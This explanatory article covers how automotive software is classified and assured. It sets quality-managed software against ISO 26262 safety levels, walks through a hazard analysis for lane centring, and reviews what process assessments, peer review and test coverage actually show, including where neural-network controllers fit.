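# Quality-managed and safety-certified software, and where machine-learned control systems fit

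## Quality-managed and safety-certified software: the basic terms

Software in a modern car controls both the brakes and the music, and carmakers vouch for it in two main ways. If a fault would do little more than annoy the driver, they rely on ordinary quality management, which means a defined development process, review by colleagues, and testing. If a fault could seriously injure someone, they also follow a safety standard, which for road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It sets stricter development rules where the danger is greater. Makers of aircraft and industrial machinery have comparable standards.

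One car usually runs both quality-managed and safety-certified software. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) lists the operating systems that car brands use for their media screens and for their safety functions. On that list, a 2021 Mercedes-Benz runs its media system on Automotive Grade Linux, which has no safety certificate. Its safety and driver-assistance functions run on Nvidia's DRIVE OS and BlackBerry's QNX, and QNX is certified to the highest safety level in ISO 26262. The same supplier may well sell both kinds of software. Wind River offers VxWorks, an operating system certified to that level, and a version of Linux with no safety certificate.

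Cars used to run the media player and the brake controller on separate computers. Traditional designs spread a car's functions over more than 100 small control computers, according to *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Carmakers are now moving those functions onto a few powerful central machines, where entertainment and safety-critical programs can share a chip. Engineers therefore have to keep track of which programs are safety-critical, because they can no longer tell from the computer a program runs on.

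A car might also use a neural network to steer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the network's rules for staying in lane by fitting them to recordings of driving. If the network fails, the car may leave the road, so the consequences are serious, as they are for the brake controller. But its developers can't point to a written rule for each steering decision, as the brake engineers can. Their evidence, a sound process and plenty of testing, looks more like the evidence for the media player. Deciding how to classify such a network requires several terms that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech.

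### Quality management and the QM label

The glossary entry *quality management* from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the ISO 9000 definition: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to quality". This definition concerns the organisation and does not mention danger. *Quality management*, an introduction from the engineering association IEEE, uses the term to cover both finding defects (quality control) and preventing them (quality assurance).

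Under ISO 26262, safety requirements carry an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Software to which no level applies is "QM", for quality-managed. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), the vocabulary part of the standard, notes that QM "is not an ASIL". The standard requires nothing of a QM program beyond normal good practice.

A hazard can be rated QM, so QM software is not necessarily harmless. Denzinger, Becker and Ulbrich (2026), in *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints*, describe QM as the class for functions without identified safety hazards, which is slightly too simple. *SafetyLens* (2020), a study of tools for displaying vehicle safety data, more accurately says that quality management is enough to manage the risk that engineers have identified. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional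 Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, assessed an ordinary brake system for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and found nine vehicle-level hazards. They rated insufficient braking as ASIL D, and rolling the wrong way because of a failed hill-hold feature as QM.

Nor does QM software stay in the dashboard. Denzinger and colleagues profiled the components of a real controller for a car's motion and drive system, and QM was the largest single class:

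| Category | Share of software components |
|---|---|
| QM | 41% |
| ASIL A | 7% |
| ASIL B | 14% |
| ASIL C | 10% |
| ASIL D | 28% |

These figures describe one controller, and the researchers abstracted them to protect trade secrets, so the exact split will differ elsewhere. But two fifths of the controller's components have no safety level, even though it moves the car.

### Functional safety and safety-rated software

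ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a brake controller receives no fresh wheel-speed reading, so it continues its last command and keeps lowering the pressure at a wheel that has already stopped slipping. The driver then gets less braking than they requested with the pedal.

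The word "unreasonable" leaves much to judgement. ISO's definition refers to what is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, suggested that standards of this type needed something more precise. Becker and colleagues explain that, in practice, engineers count the risk as reasonable once they have fulfilled the standard's recommendations. The risk that remains is at a level the industry accepts.

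A network that steers a vehicle can be dangerous without malfunctioning. It might misread faded lane markings and drift towards the verge while every chip and every line of code works as designed. Engineers call this a problem of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which has a separate standard, ISO 21448.

Safety-rated software carries an ASIL, or the equivalent in another industry, and has to follow the standard's requirements for that level. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives examples of each level. Losing the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A, and a brake-light outage is ASIL B. Certain kinds of unintended braking or acceleration reach ASIL C. An airbag that fires for no reason is ASIL D, as are some failures of self-steering. Engineers assign these levels by judging how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved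 could still avoid the harm.

The level is assigned first to a requirement, such as "prevent unintended braking". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes how engineers refine such a goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on particular hardware and software. The level determines how much rigour each piece of software needs. None of these steps depends on whether a programmer or a training procedure produced the software, so a steering function whose failure warrants ASIL D is assigned that level in either case.

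### Rated, certified and approved

"Safety-rated" and "safety-certified" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A company can develop a brake controller to ASIL D, have it assessed, and sell it without any certificate. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, tells its customers that applying ISO 26262 is not mandatory, although the standard counts as the state of the art and carmakers increasingly demand it of their suppliers. The standard provides for assessment, an examination of whether a system or component achieves the standard's objectives. It specifies a degree of independence for the assessor, who may still work for the company that developed the product.

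Software is safety-certified when an independent body has attested that it conforms to a named standard within a stated scope. The scope matters because certificates can cover a product, an organisation's way of working, or a tool. TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety of Automotive Components* lists, among the company's services, certificates for electronic components and separate certificates for a manufacturer's system for managing functional safety. The second kind does not certify any product. Siemens' *SGS TUV Saar certification and ISO 26262:2018* presents a certified report on Polarion, the company's software for managing requirements and development work, and warns customers that the report cannot replace their own work to show that the tool is fit for their project.

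Certificates for components are limited because ISO defines "ASIL capability" as the capability to meet *assumed* safety requirements at a given level. Makers of operating systems and code libraries do not know which cars will use their products, so they assume a set of requirements and build to those. The carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. A component's rating also does not extend to the software that runs on it. According to Simon and colleagues, Nvidia's DRIVE OS 6 is rated ASIL D, but a driving network does not become ASIL D software by running on it.

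Type approval is a public authority's permission to sell a vehicle, system or component. TÜV Rheinland lists its approval work, such as for steering under UN Regulation 79 and brakes under Regulation 13, separately from its voluntary certificates. The United States does not require type approval for cars, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Van Eikema Hommes points out that these standards mostly set pass-or-fail performance tests. ISO 26262 governs how engineers develop a product and sets no performance target for the finished product. Aviation ties development standards more closely to regulation, since the Federal Aviation Administration recognises the software standard DO-178C as one acceptable way to meet its airworthiness rules.

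A car can have type approval, contain an operating system with an ASIL D certificate, and run a lot of QM software. These are three separate judgements, and none of them means that the car drives well.

### Verification and validation

Verification is the check that a product meets its specification. Validation is the check that the specification is right for the use.

A smoke alarm's specification might require a loud tone within thirty seconds of smoke reaching the sensor. A laboratory blows smoke at the alarm, times the tone, measures its volume and passes it, so the alarm is verified. Then a deaf tenant sleeps through it. The alarm met its specification, but the specification was wrong for a tenant who can't hear the tone. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, but visiting the tenant would have.

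Engineers can easily neglect the second check, because the world outside the specification gives them nothing as definite to test against. Yet Van Eikema Hommes, drawing on earlier safety research, reports that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements rather than from code that fails to meet them. For a function like "steer sensibly in traffic", most of the difficulty is in writing the specification.

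### What a learned controller consists of

A learned controller is software whose control behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that programmers wrote.

The training data are examples, such as camera footage paired with the steering angle that a human driver chose at each moment. A training program runs through them many times and adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, to bring the network's output closer to the recorded choice. Developers then usually freeze the weights and ship them as a file. In the car, a conventional program called the inference code loads that file and, many times a second, computes an output from the weights and the latest sensor readings. In symbols, the output is *u* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the sensor input, *w* is the weights set by training, and *f* is the function that programmers write.

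Engineers can specify, review and test the inference code much like any other program, because it does arithmetic with a known right answer. The driving behaviour is mostly in the weights, which contain no lines of code to review. Bad weights will produce bad driving even when the inference code is correct. This is presumably why ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the trained model as an example of an "AI element" whose errors need attention.

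Networks also differ in how much of the driving they do. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) sketches a design in which one internal representation of the scene can feed several kinds of output: a map that labels each part of the image, three-dimensional boxes around objects, or driving commands. A perception network produces only the labels and boxes. Its output might be "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead", and rules written by a programmer then trigger braking. An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a steering and speed command or a planned path.

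Only the end-to-end model is a learned controller in the strict sense. The perception network is closer to a learned sensor that feeds a written controller. With a perception network, someone checking the system can compare the list of detected objects with what was on the road, and can read the braking rule. An end-to-end model may produce no such list, and it has no written rule. The perception network is still important, because the braking rule cannot respond to a pedestrian the network misses.

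### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a steering error matters also depends on whether a human is watching. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its document J3016. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the human must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the driving. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, however capable the system seems.

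Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system does all the driving under set conditions and the human may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system must bring the car to safety by itself if something goes wrong, so a robotaxi can run with nobody at the wheel. Systems at both levels work within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they are designed for. Level 5 would have no such limits.

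The levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving, and they don't rate the system's quality. A company could put the same network into a Level 2 product and a Level 4 product, and the difference would be who has to catch its mistakes. The safety standard ISO 26262 still covers a function when a human is at the wheel. NHTSA has applied the standard's hazard analysis to automated lane centring, a steering function, and the U.S. Department of Transportation has published a similar analysis of Level 0 to Level 2 systems on a 40-foot city bus. The bus had many of the same basic hazards as other vehicles, plus some that came from how transit buses operate.

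### The standards in order of date

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000 as a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It defines four safety integrity levels. ISO adapted it to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms as ISO 26262 in November 2011. The second edition of ISO 26262, issued in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO 21448 followed in 2022 and covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came out in December 2024, and ISO already lists it for revision.

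UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) projected that the third edition of ISO 26262 would be released in 2027 and would cover artificial intelligence, among other topics. The draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. ISO's scope statement excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which for a network that steers would mean how well it steers when nothing is broken.

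## How a hazard analysis assigns a category

Engineers choose between QM and the four ASILs early in a project, often before anyone has written the software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets the rules for this process, which it calls hazard analysis and risk assessment. The team works out what a function does, how it could go wrong and what would then happen to people, without considering the quality of the code.

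### From function to hazardous event

A lane-centring function detects the lane markings, plans a path along the lane and steers the car back when it strays. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, breaks a generic version into 24 smaller functions, such as detecting the left-hand marking or calculating how hard to turn the wheel.

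They then applied seven prompts to each function: it might fail completely, do too much, do too little, work intermittently, act in the wrong direction, act without a request, or stick. For the steering calculation, "wrong direction" means the system turns the wheel clockwise when it should turn it anticlockwise. They identified 153 possible malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to danger.

Many of these malfunctions have the same effect on the car. The analysts used a second method, which looks for unsafe commands, to help reduce them to five hazards. The system could steer too little, steer too much, cut out unexpectedly, mishandle the transfer of control to or from the driver, or interfere with another system.

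The danger also depends on the driving situation. Too little steering may do no harm at walking pace on an empty road, but it could kill someone at 120 km/h on a bend. The analysts therefore paired each hazard with 48 driving situations, built from the car's speed, the type of road, the presence of pedestrians and whether the driver was manoeuvring. A hazard in a particular situation is called a hazardous event, and each one gets its own scores.

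The list covers only malfunctions in the electronics. Becker and colleagues left out perception failures that occur while the electronics work properly, which are SOTIF problems.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Analysts give each hazardous event three scores:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
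| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Severity is the harm expected if the crash happens. One method in the standard uses a medical scale of injuries from 0 to 6. An event is rated S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury.

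Exposure refers to how often the car is in a given situation, not how often the software fails. Becker and colleagues gave high-speed driving on a divided highway the top class, E4, because it takes up more than a tenth of a car's operating time.

Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The person involved is usually the driver, but the definition also includes passengers and people near the car. An annex to the standard gives rough numbers for the classes. At least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

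The analysts then look up the category:

| Severity | Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 | C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C3 | A | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a shortcut. If none of the three classes is zero, the sum of their numbers determines the category. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event with a zero in any class is also QM.

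Half of the 36 combinations are rated QM, and only one is rated ASIL D. Becker and colleagues used the 2011 edition of the standard, but the table has not changed since. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives each combination the same category as Becker and colleagues do.

The analysts assume that the malfunction has happened and rate what follows. Because none of the three scores measures how likely the software is to fail, a team can't get a lower category by promising to write good code.

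### The lane-centring function, scored

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the lane-centring function suddenly steers it towards a solid object beside the road. Someone could easily die, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. Those two scores add up to 7, and the category now depends on the controllability score.

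Some systems limit how hard the function can turn the wheel, for example to 3 newton-metres of torque, so that the driver can overpower it. Becker and colleagues describe such limits but do not rate a system that has one. If an attentive driver could hold the wheel against the motor, C1 would be a reasonable score, and the total of 8 would give ASIL B. If practically anyone could do it easily, the score would be C0 and the category QM.

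Without the torque limit, Becker and colleagues scored the event C3 even with the driver supervising, presumably because the car could leave its lane before anyone had time to respond. The total is then 10, which is ASIL D. The score is still C3 with no driver, and a torque limit would help little because nobody would be holding the wheel against the motor.

The opposite malfunction, too little steering, shows the driver's effect more clearly because the analysts rated it on the same kind of road with different drivers. In the appendices that NHTSA published with the study, the event is C1 and the category is ASIL B if an attentive driver is just following the lane. If the driver is in the middle of a manoeuvre, and so is probably already steering, the event is C0 and the category is QM. Becker and colleagues also considered a driver who has stopped paying attention, which makes the event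 C3 and the category ASIL D.

| Malfunction | Who could intervene | Scores | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much steering, with a torque limit (illustrative) | Attentive driver | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| Too much steering, no limit | Attentive driver | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |
| Too much steering, no limit | Nobody | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |
| Too little steering | Driver already manoeuvring | C0 | QM |
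| Too little steering | Attentive driver | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| Too little steering | Inattentive driver | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The same code could be running in each of the last three rows, although their categories range from QM to ASIL D. A hazard takes the highest level it reaches in any situation, so too little steering is ASIL B overall for a function with an attentive driver and ASIL D for one without.

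Becker and colleagues left safety measures such as redundant sensors out of the hazard analysis and added them only when they wrote the requirements. By the same logic, a software check on torque inside the lane-centring function should not lower the hazard's rating. The check would be a way of meeting the ASIL D requirement and would itself have to be built to that level. A steering motor that is physically too weak to overpower the driver is different, because no software fault could make it stronger.

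### From the safety goal to the component

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which takes the hazard's level. One such goal is to prevent excessive steering that moves the car out of its lane. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements for the lane-centring system. According to Schildbach, a requirement that serves several goals takes the highest level among them, and a software component takes the highest level among the requirements it implements. For example, a small routine that reads the car's speed becomes ASIL D if it implements even one ASIL D requirement.

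When engineers divide a system's safety requirements among its components, they can sometimes lower a requirement's level by splitting it between independent components, which is called decomposition. If several programs share a controller, all of them have to meet the highest level assigned to any of them, unless the engineers can show that the lower-rated programs can't interfere with the higher-rated ones.

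A component is QM when it inherits no requirement with an ASIL, so rating a whole subsystem at once is risky. *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements-tracking software, gives the example of a car's heating and ventilation. Cabin comfort is QM, but the same hardware also demists the windscreen, a function that is not QM because a driver who can't see ahead is in danger.

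The same movement of the car can receive different levels depending on which system has the fault. *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compares the lane-centring results with those for steering and brakes. Unwanted sideways motion is ASIL D when the fault is in the steering and ASIL B when it is in the brakes, because after a brake fault the driver can still steer to correct the car.

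QM is therefore a finding about risk, not about how well the code is written. Even an event that could kill someone can be QM. One row in NHTSA's appendices describes a car that steers too little and hits a pedestrian on an undivided main road at between 40 and 100 km/h. The severity is S3, but the analysts judged the situation uncommon (E2) and simple for the driver to control (C1), which adds up to 6. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise rated the unintended activation of a hands-off driving feature as QM, reasoning that the driver remains responsible for the car.

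### Whether to count on the driver

According to the Jama Software guide, teams argue about controllability more than about the other two scores, because it depends on assumptions about an attentive driver.

Developers of driver assistance have a reasonable case for counting on the driver to respond to a fault. A Level 2 system requires the driver to watch the road, and the standard's definition of controllability refers to people reacting in time. If analysts ignored the driver, a lane-centring fault that most people would correct with a nudge of the wheel could get the same rating as a total loss of steering.

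Critics answer that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely goes wrong. Brewer and colleagues connect this to the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. Automation can leave the driver with so little to do that their attention wanders. Better automation may make the problem worse, since it gives the driver fewer reasons to pay attention.

Brewer and colleagues also collected measurements of how drivers respond. In simulator experiments, drivers who had spent less than an hour with automated driving took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than they did when driving manually. At 120 km/h, a car travels another 27 to 50 metres in that time. A study of lane-departure warnings found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, and that their cars strayed at most about a metre out of the lane. Other research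 suggested that drivers need around 10 seconds to refocus on the road, and a car at that speed would travel more than 300 metres in that time.

The last two figures are far apart because turning the wheel is much quicker than understanding the traffic. The 0.7-second figure also depends on a warning, which a lane-centring function won't give if it steers wrongly without detecting its own fault. All of these studies date from 2018 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for current cars and drivers, but the rating doesn't depend on them. When Becker and colleagues assumed an inattentive driver at Level 2, four of their five hazards rose from ASIL B to ASIL D. The fifth, too much steering, was already ASIL D.

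The developers' best reply is driver monitoring. A camera or a sensor in the steering wheel detects when the driver stops paying attention, and the car prompts them to resume. Becker and colleagues accept the principle and kept the lower ratings for Level 2 systems whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged. However, they assumed that such designs work and did not measure the effect.

There are reasons to doubt that a rating should rely on driver monitoring. A torque sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but the driver may still be looking at a phone. The car's response can also create a new danger. Becker and colleagues cite one owner's manual in which the system may warn the driver and switch itself off within five seconds, which leaves nobody steering if the driver still isn't paying attention. Once a rating depends on monitoring, the monitoring equipment is part of the safety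 argument, so the analysts wrote safety requirements for those sensors too.

On this evidence, the critics are right about cars that only tell the driver to watch the road. ASIL B seems defensible for a system that monitors the driver if its developer can show that it detects inattention early and keeps steering until the driver responds.

From Level 3 upwards the driver may look away, and the controllability score is much less open to dispute. Becker and colleagues scored too much steering at Level 3 as C3 because a driver might not take over promptly. For Levels 4 and 5 they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and chose C3 as the most cautious score, noting that some of these vehicles would have no steering wheel. Schildbach also expects automated vehicles to score C3 in general, and therefore to receive high ASILs.

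Because there is no driver to assess, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose scoring how reliably the vehicle hands control to its own backup system and reaches a safe state before a fault causes harm. The score would apply only to stated conditions, since a vehicle designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so where the shoulder is blocked. They would also measure how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

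These measurements would be useful, but using the first to set an ASIL would be circular. Analysts normally rate the hazard first, and the rating determines how dependable the backup must be. If a good backup lowered the rating, it would also lower the standard the backup had to meet. Shinde and colleagues offer the idea as a supplement for standards bodies to consider. The project page for *Road vehicles* at DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of work on a new Part 3 to October 2024, so the next edition may include an official answer.

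### Levels in other industries

Other industries also sort software by the danger of its failure, but they use different scales:

| Standard | Levels, lowest to highest | Basis of the level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | QM, A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| DO-178C, aircraft software | E, D, C, B, A | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard |
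| IEC 61508, general industry | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Target failure rate of the safety function |
| EN 50716, railway software | Basic integrity, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Target failure rate of the safety function |

The letters run in opposite directions in cars and aircraft, so A is the most demanding level in aviation and the least demanding ASIL. Aviation's level E resembles QM in that DO-178C sets no objectives for it, but it is only for software whose failure has no effect on safety. QM can include a fatal event that is rare or easy to avoid.

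IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures at each level. For a safety function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. The Jama Software guide warns that engineers can't convert these levels into ASILs, because an ASIL comes from a judgement about one hazardous event. A supplier that sells the same component to carmakers and factories needs separate evidence for each.

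The class most similar to QM is basic integrity, a railway class below level 1. It covers software with no safety role and also functions whose safety targets are less demanding than those of level 1. The railway standard sets development requirements for this software, whereas ISO 26262 leaves QM software to the manufacturer's ordinary quality management.

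## What quality management, peer review and testing show

Ordinary quality management takes a lot of work at a serious car supplier, and two industry documents define most of it. IATF 16949 covers the supplier's whole quality system, including its factories, while Automotive SPICE covers how the supplier develops software and electronics.

### The supplier's quality system

The International Automotive Task Force, a group of carmakers and trade associations, publishes IATF 16949, which adds car-industry requirements to the general quality standard ISO 9001. Independent auditors certify suppliers against it, and many carmakers won't buy parts from uncertified suppliers. A supplier whose parts contain software must have a quality-assurance process for that software and must assess its own ability to develop it.

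Automotive SPICE gives suppliers a detailed way to make that assessment. It overlaps enough with IATF 16949 that Buglione, Fabbrini and Lami mapped it to that standard's predecessor in *A Mapping between Automotive SPICE and ISO/TS 16949:2009 to support process improvement*. The Quality Management Center of the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA QMC) maintains Automotive SPICE. It published version 4.0, *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model*, in 2023 and a preview of version 4.1, under the same title, in April 2026.

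The model divides development into processes, and pairs most of the things engineers write down with a check:

| What engineers write down | How they check the product against it |
|---|---|
| What customers and the law require | Validation of the finished product in its real surroundings |
| System requirements | System verification |
| Software requirements | Verification of the complete software |
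| Software architecture | Component and integration verification |
| Detailed design of each unit | Unit verification, such as code review, static analysis and unit tests |

Static analysis uses a tool to look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. A unit is a small piece of software, often a single function.

Engineers also link each requirement to its design, code and tests, which they call tracing. They can follow the links from the requirements to find any that nobody has tested, or from the code to find features that nobody asked for. VDA QMC warns that a link between two items does not prove that they agree, so someone still has to read both.

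Configuration control tracks which versions of the requirements, code and tests belong together. A test result applies only to the version tested, so engineers freeze a matching set before a release. After that, anyone who wants a change has to file a request. Colleagues work out what else the change would affect, and someone has to approve it before work starts.

### What an assessor examines

Assessors gather evidence by interviewing the people who do the work and by reading what they produced. The assessor guidelines from VDA QMC (2026) suggest using both sources for the same point, so an engineer's account of how the team reviews code should match the review records. If a supplier has no evidence that it carries out a process, the assessors should normally rate the process "not achieved" rather than leave it out.

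Each process gets its own capability level:

| Level | Name | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | The process is missing or fails to achieve its purpose |
| 1 | Performed | The process achieves its purpose |
| 2 | Managed | The team also plans and monitors the work and controls its outputs |
| 3 | Established | The project follows a standard process that the organisation maintains |
| 4 | Predictable | Measurements show that the process stays within set limits |
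| 5 | Innovating | The organisation keeps improving the process |

Assessors derive the level from percentage scores. Suppose they score a supplier's unit verification at 90% for achieving its purpose, 60% for planning and 55% for document control. Level 2 requires more than 85% for the first score and more than 50% for the other two, so the process reaches level 2. If document control scored 45%, the process would drop to level 1, even though the engineers ran the same tests.

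A capability level describes how a team works and doesn't give a defect rate for the product. According to VDA QMC, most car-industry assessments go no higher than level 3, and statistical measurement of the process becomes compulsory only at level 4. A supplier can therefore reach level 3 without showing that its defect rate stays within any limit.

Automotive SPICE also leaves the choice of methods to the supplier. For example, it requires "sufficient coverage" from a set of tests but doesn't define how much is sufficient. But under its guidelines, assessors should lower the score if a supplier keeps approving the same exception to its standard process without revising the process.

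A level covers only the processes that were assessed, so anyone relying on it needs to know which those were. In one example in the guidelines, the customer asks for ten processes to be assessed, but the final report rates only eight, omitting supplier monitoring and the final system tests. The customer must approve such omissions, but someone who sees only the level wouldn't know about them. Assessors rate the machine-learning processes only if the project includes them. Eclipse S-CORE's *ASPICE 4.0*, which lists the processes that one automotive software platform applies, leaves them out. There are also shorter checks, such as VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Potential Analysis* (2024), which concentrates on level 1.

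Safety-rated software also goes through these assessments. *Automotive SPICE Introduction*, a set of anonymous online notes, reports that work at ASIL C or D typically calls for level 3, but it cites no survey.

### Peer review

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal way for programmers to inspect each other's work. Each member of a small team first studies the code alone. The team then meets, and a member other than the author explains the code piece by piece while the others look for errors. A moderator records each error and later checks that the author has fixed it.

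Most programmers now use a lighter method of review, the pull request. A developer proposes a change, and a website shows which lines would be different. A colleague reads those lines when convenient, perhaps leaves comments, and approves the change. The reviewer usually sees only the change and the code around it, and so can easily miss an error that depends on code elsewhere.

Formal inspection did well in early measurements. Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the errors discovered during development of a business program of about 4,400 lines. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili summarised many studies in 2001 and reported that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. These percentages exclude defects that nobody found, so the true rates are lower.

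Later studies of lighter reviews looked at what reviewers write. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius found in 2009 that roughly three quarters of the problems reviewers identified made code harder to maintain but did not affect what it did. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found in 2013 that only about one in eight review comments at Microsoft concerned a defect, and most of those were about small, local problems. Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported in 2015 that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect.

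One set of numbers measures the share of defects that reviewers catch, and the other measures the share of comments that concern defects, so they don't conflict. A reviewer could find every defect in a change and still comment mostly on variable names. The later studies still suggest that reviewers spend much of their effort on readability and on learning how the code works, which is useful but isn't strong evidence that the code is correct.

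Reviewers also have limited time, and AI coding tools have increased the demands on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

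| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines. Reviewers responded mainly by approving more changes without comment.

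The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The AI reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer did, or the humans may not have been catching many serious defects before, which would fit the Microsoft findings. More defects may also have got through without anyone noticing yet. He and colleagues say that their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage, because counting reversals misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

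Human review has declined in some places but not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The large drop, from about 50% to below 30%, was among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation.

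Neither study covers car suppliers, which may have stricter rules, but both are relevant to how much an assessor can learn from review records. An approval without comments shows only that a colleague accepted the change, not whether they studied the code for an hour or glanced at it.

### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows that the software gave the expected output for one set of inputs, starting from one internal state. Testers have to argue that the inputs they chose represent the rest. Coverage measures support part of that argument by showing how much of the code the tests ran.

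Here is a five-line function that passes on a steering request unless it should switch the steering off:

```
def steer(request, fault, fast, hands_off):
    output = request
    if fault or (fast and hands_off):
        output = 0
    return output
```

The function sets the output to zero if there is a fault, or if the car is going fast and the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. A single test in which a fault is present runs every statement, so it achieves 100% coverage, but it doesn't check that the function passes on a request when there is no fault.

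Branch coverage requires the tests to make each decision come out both true and false. A second test, with no fault, a slow car and hands on the wheel, makes the condition false and brings branch coverage to 100%. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the last two conditions, the function would switch off whenever the car was going fast, but both tests would still pass.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Four tests are enough here:

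| Test | Fault | Fast | Hands off | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Request |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Request |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

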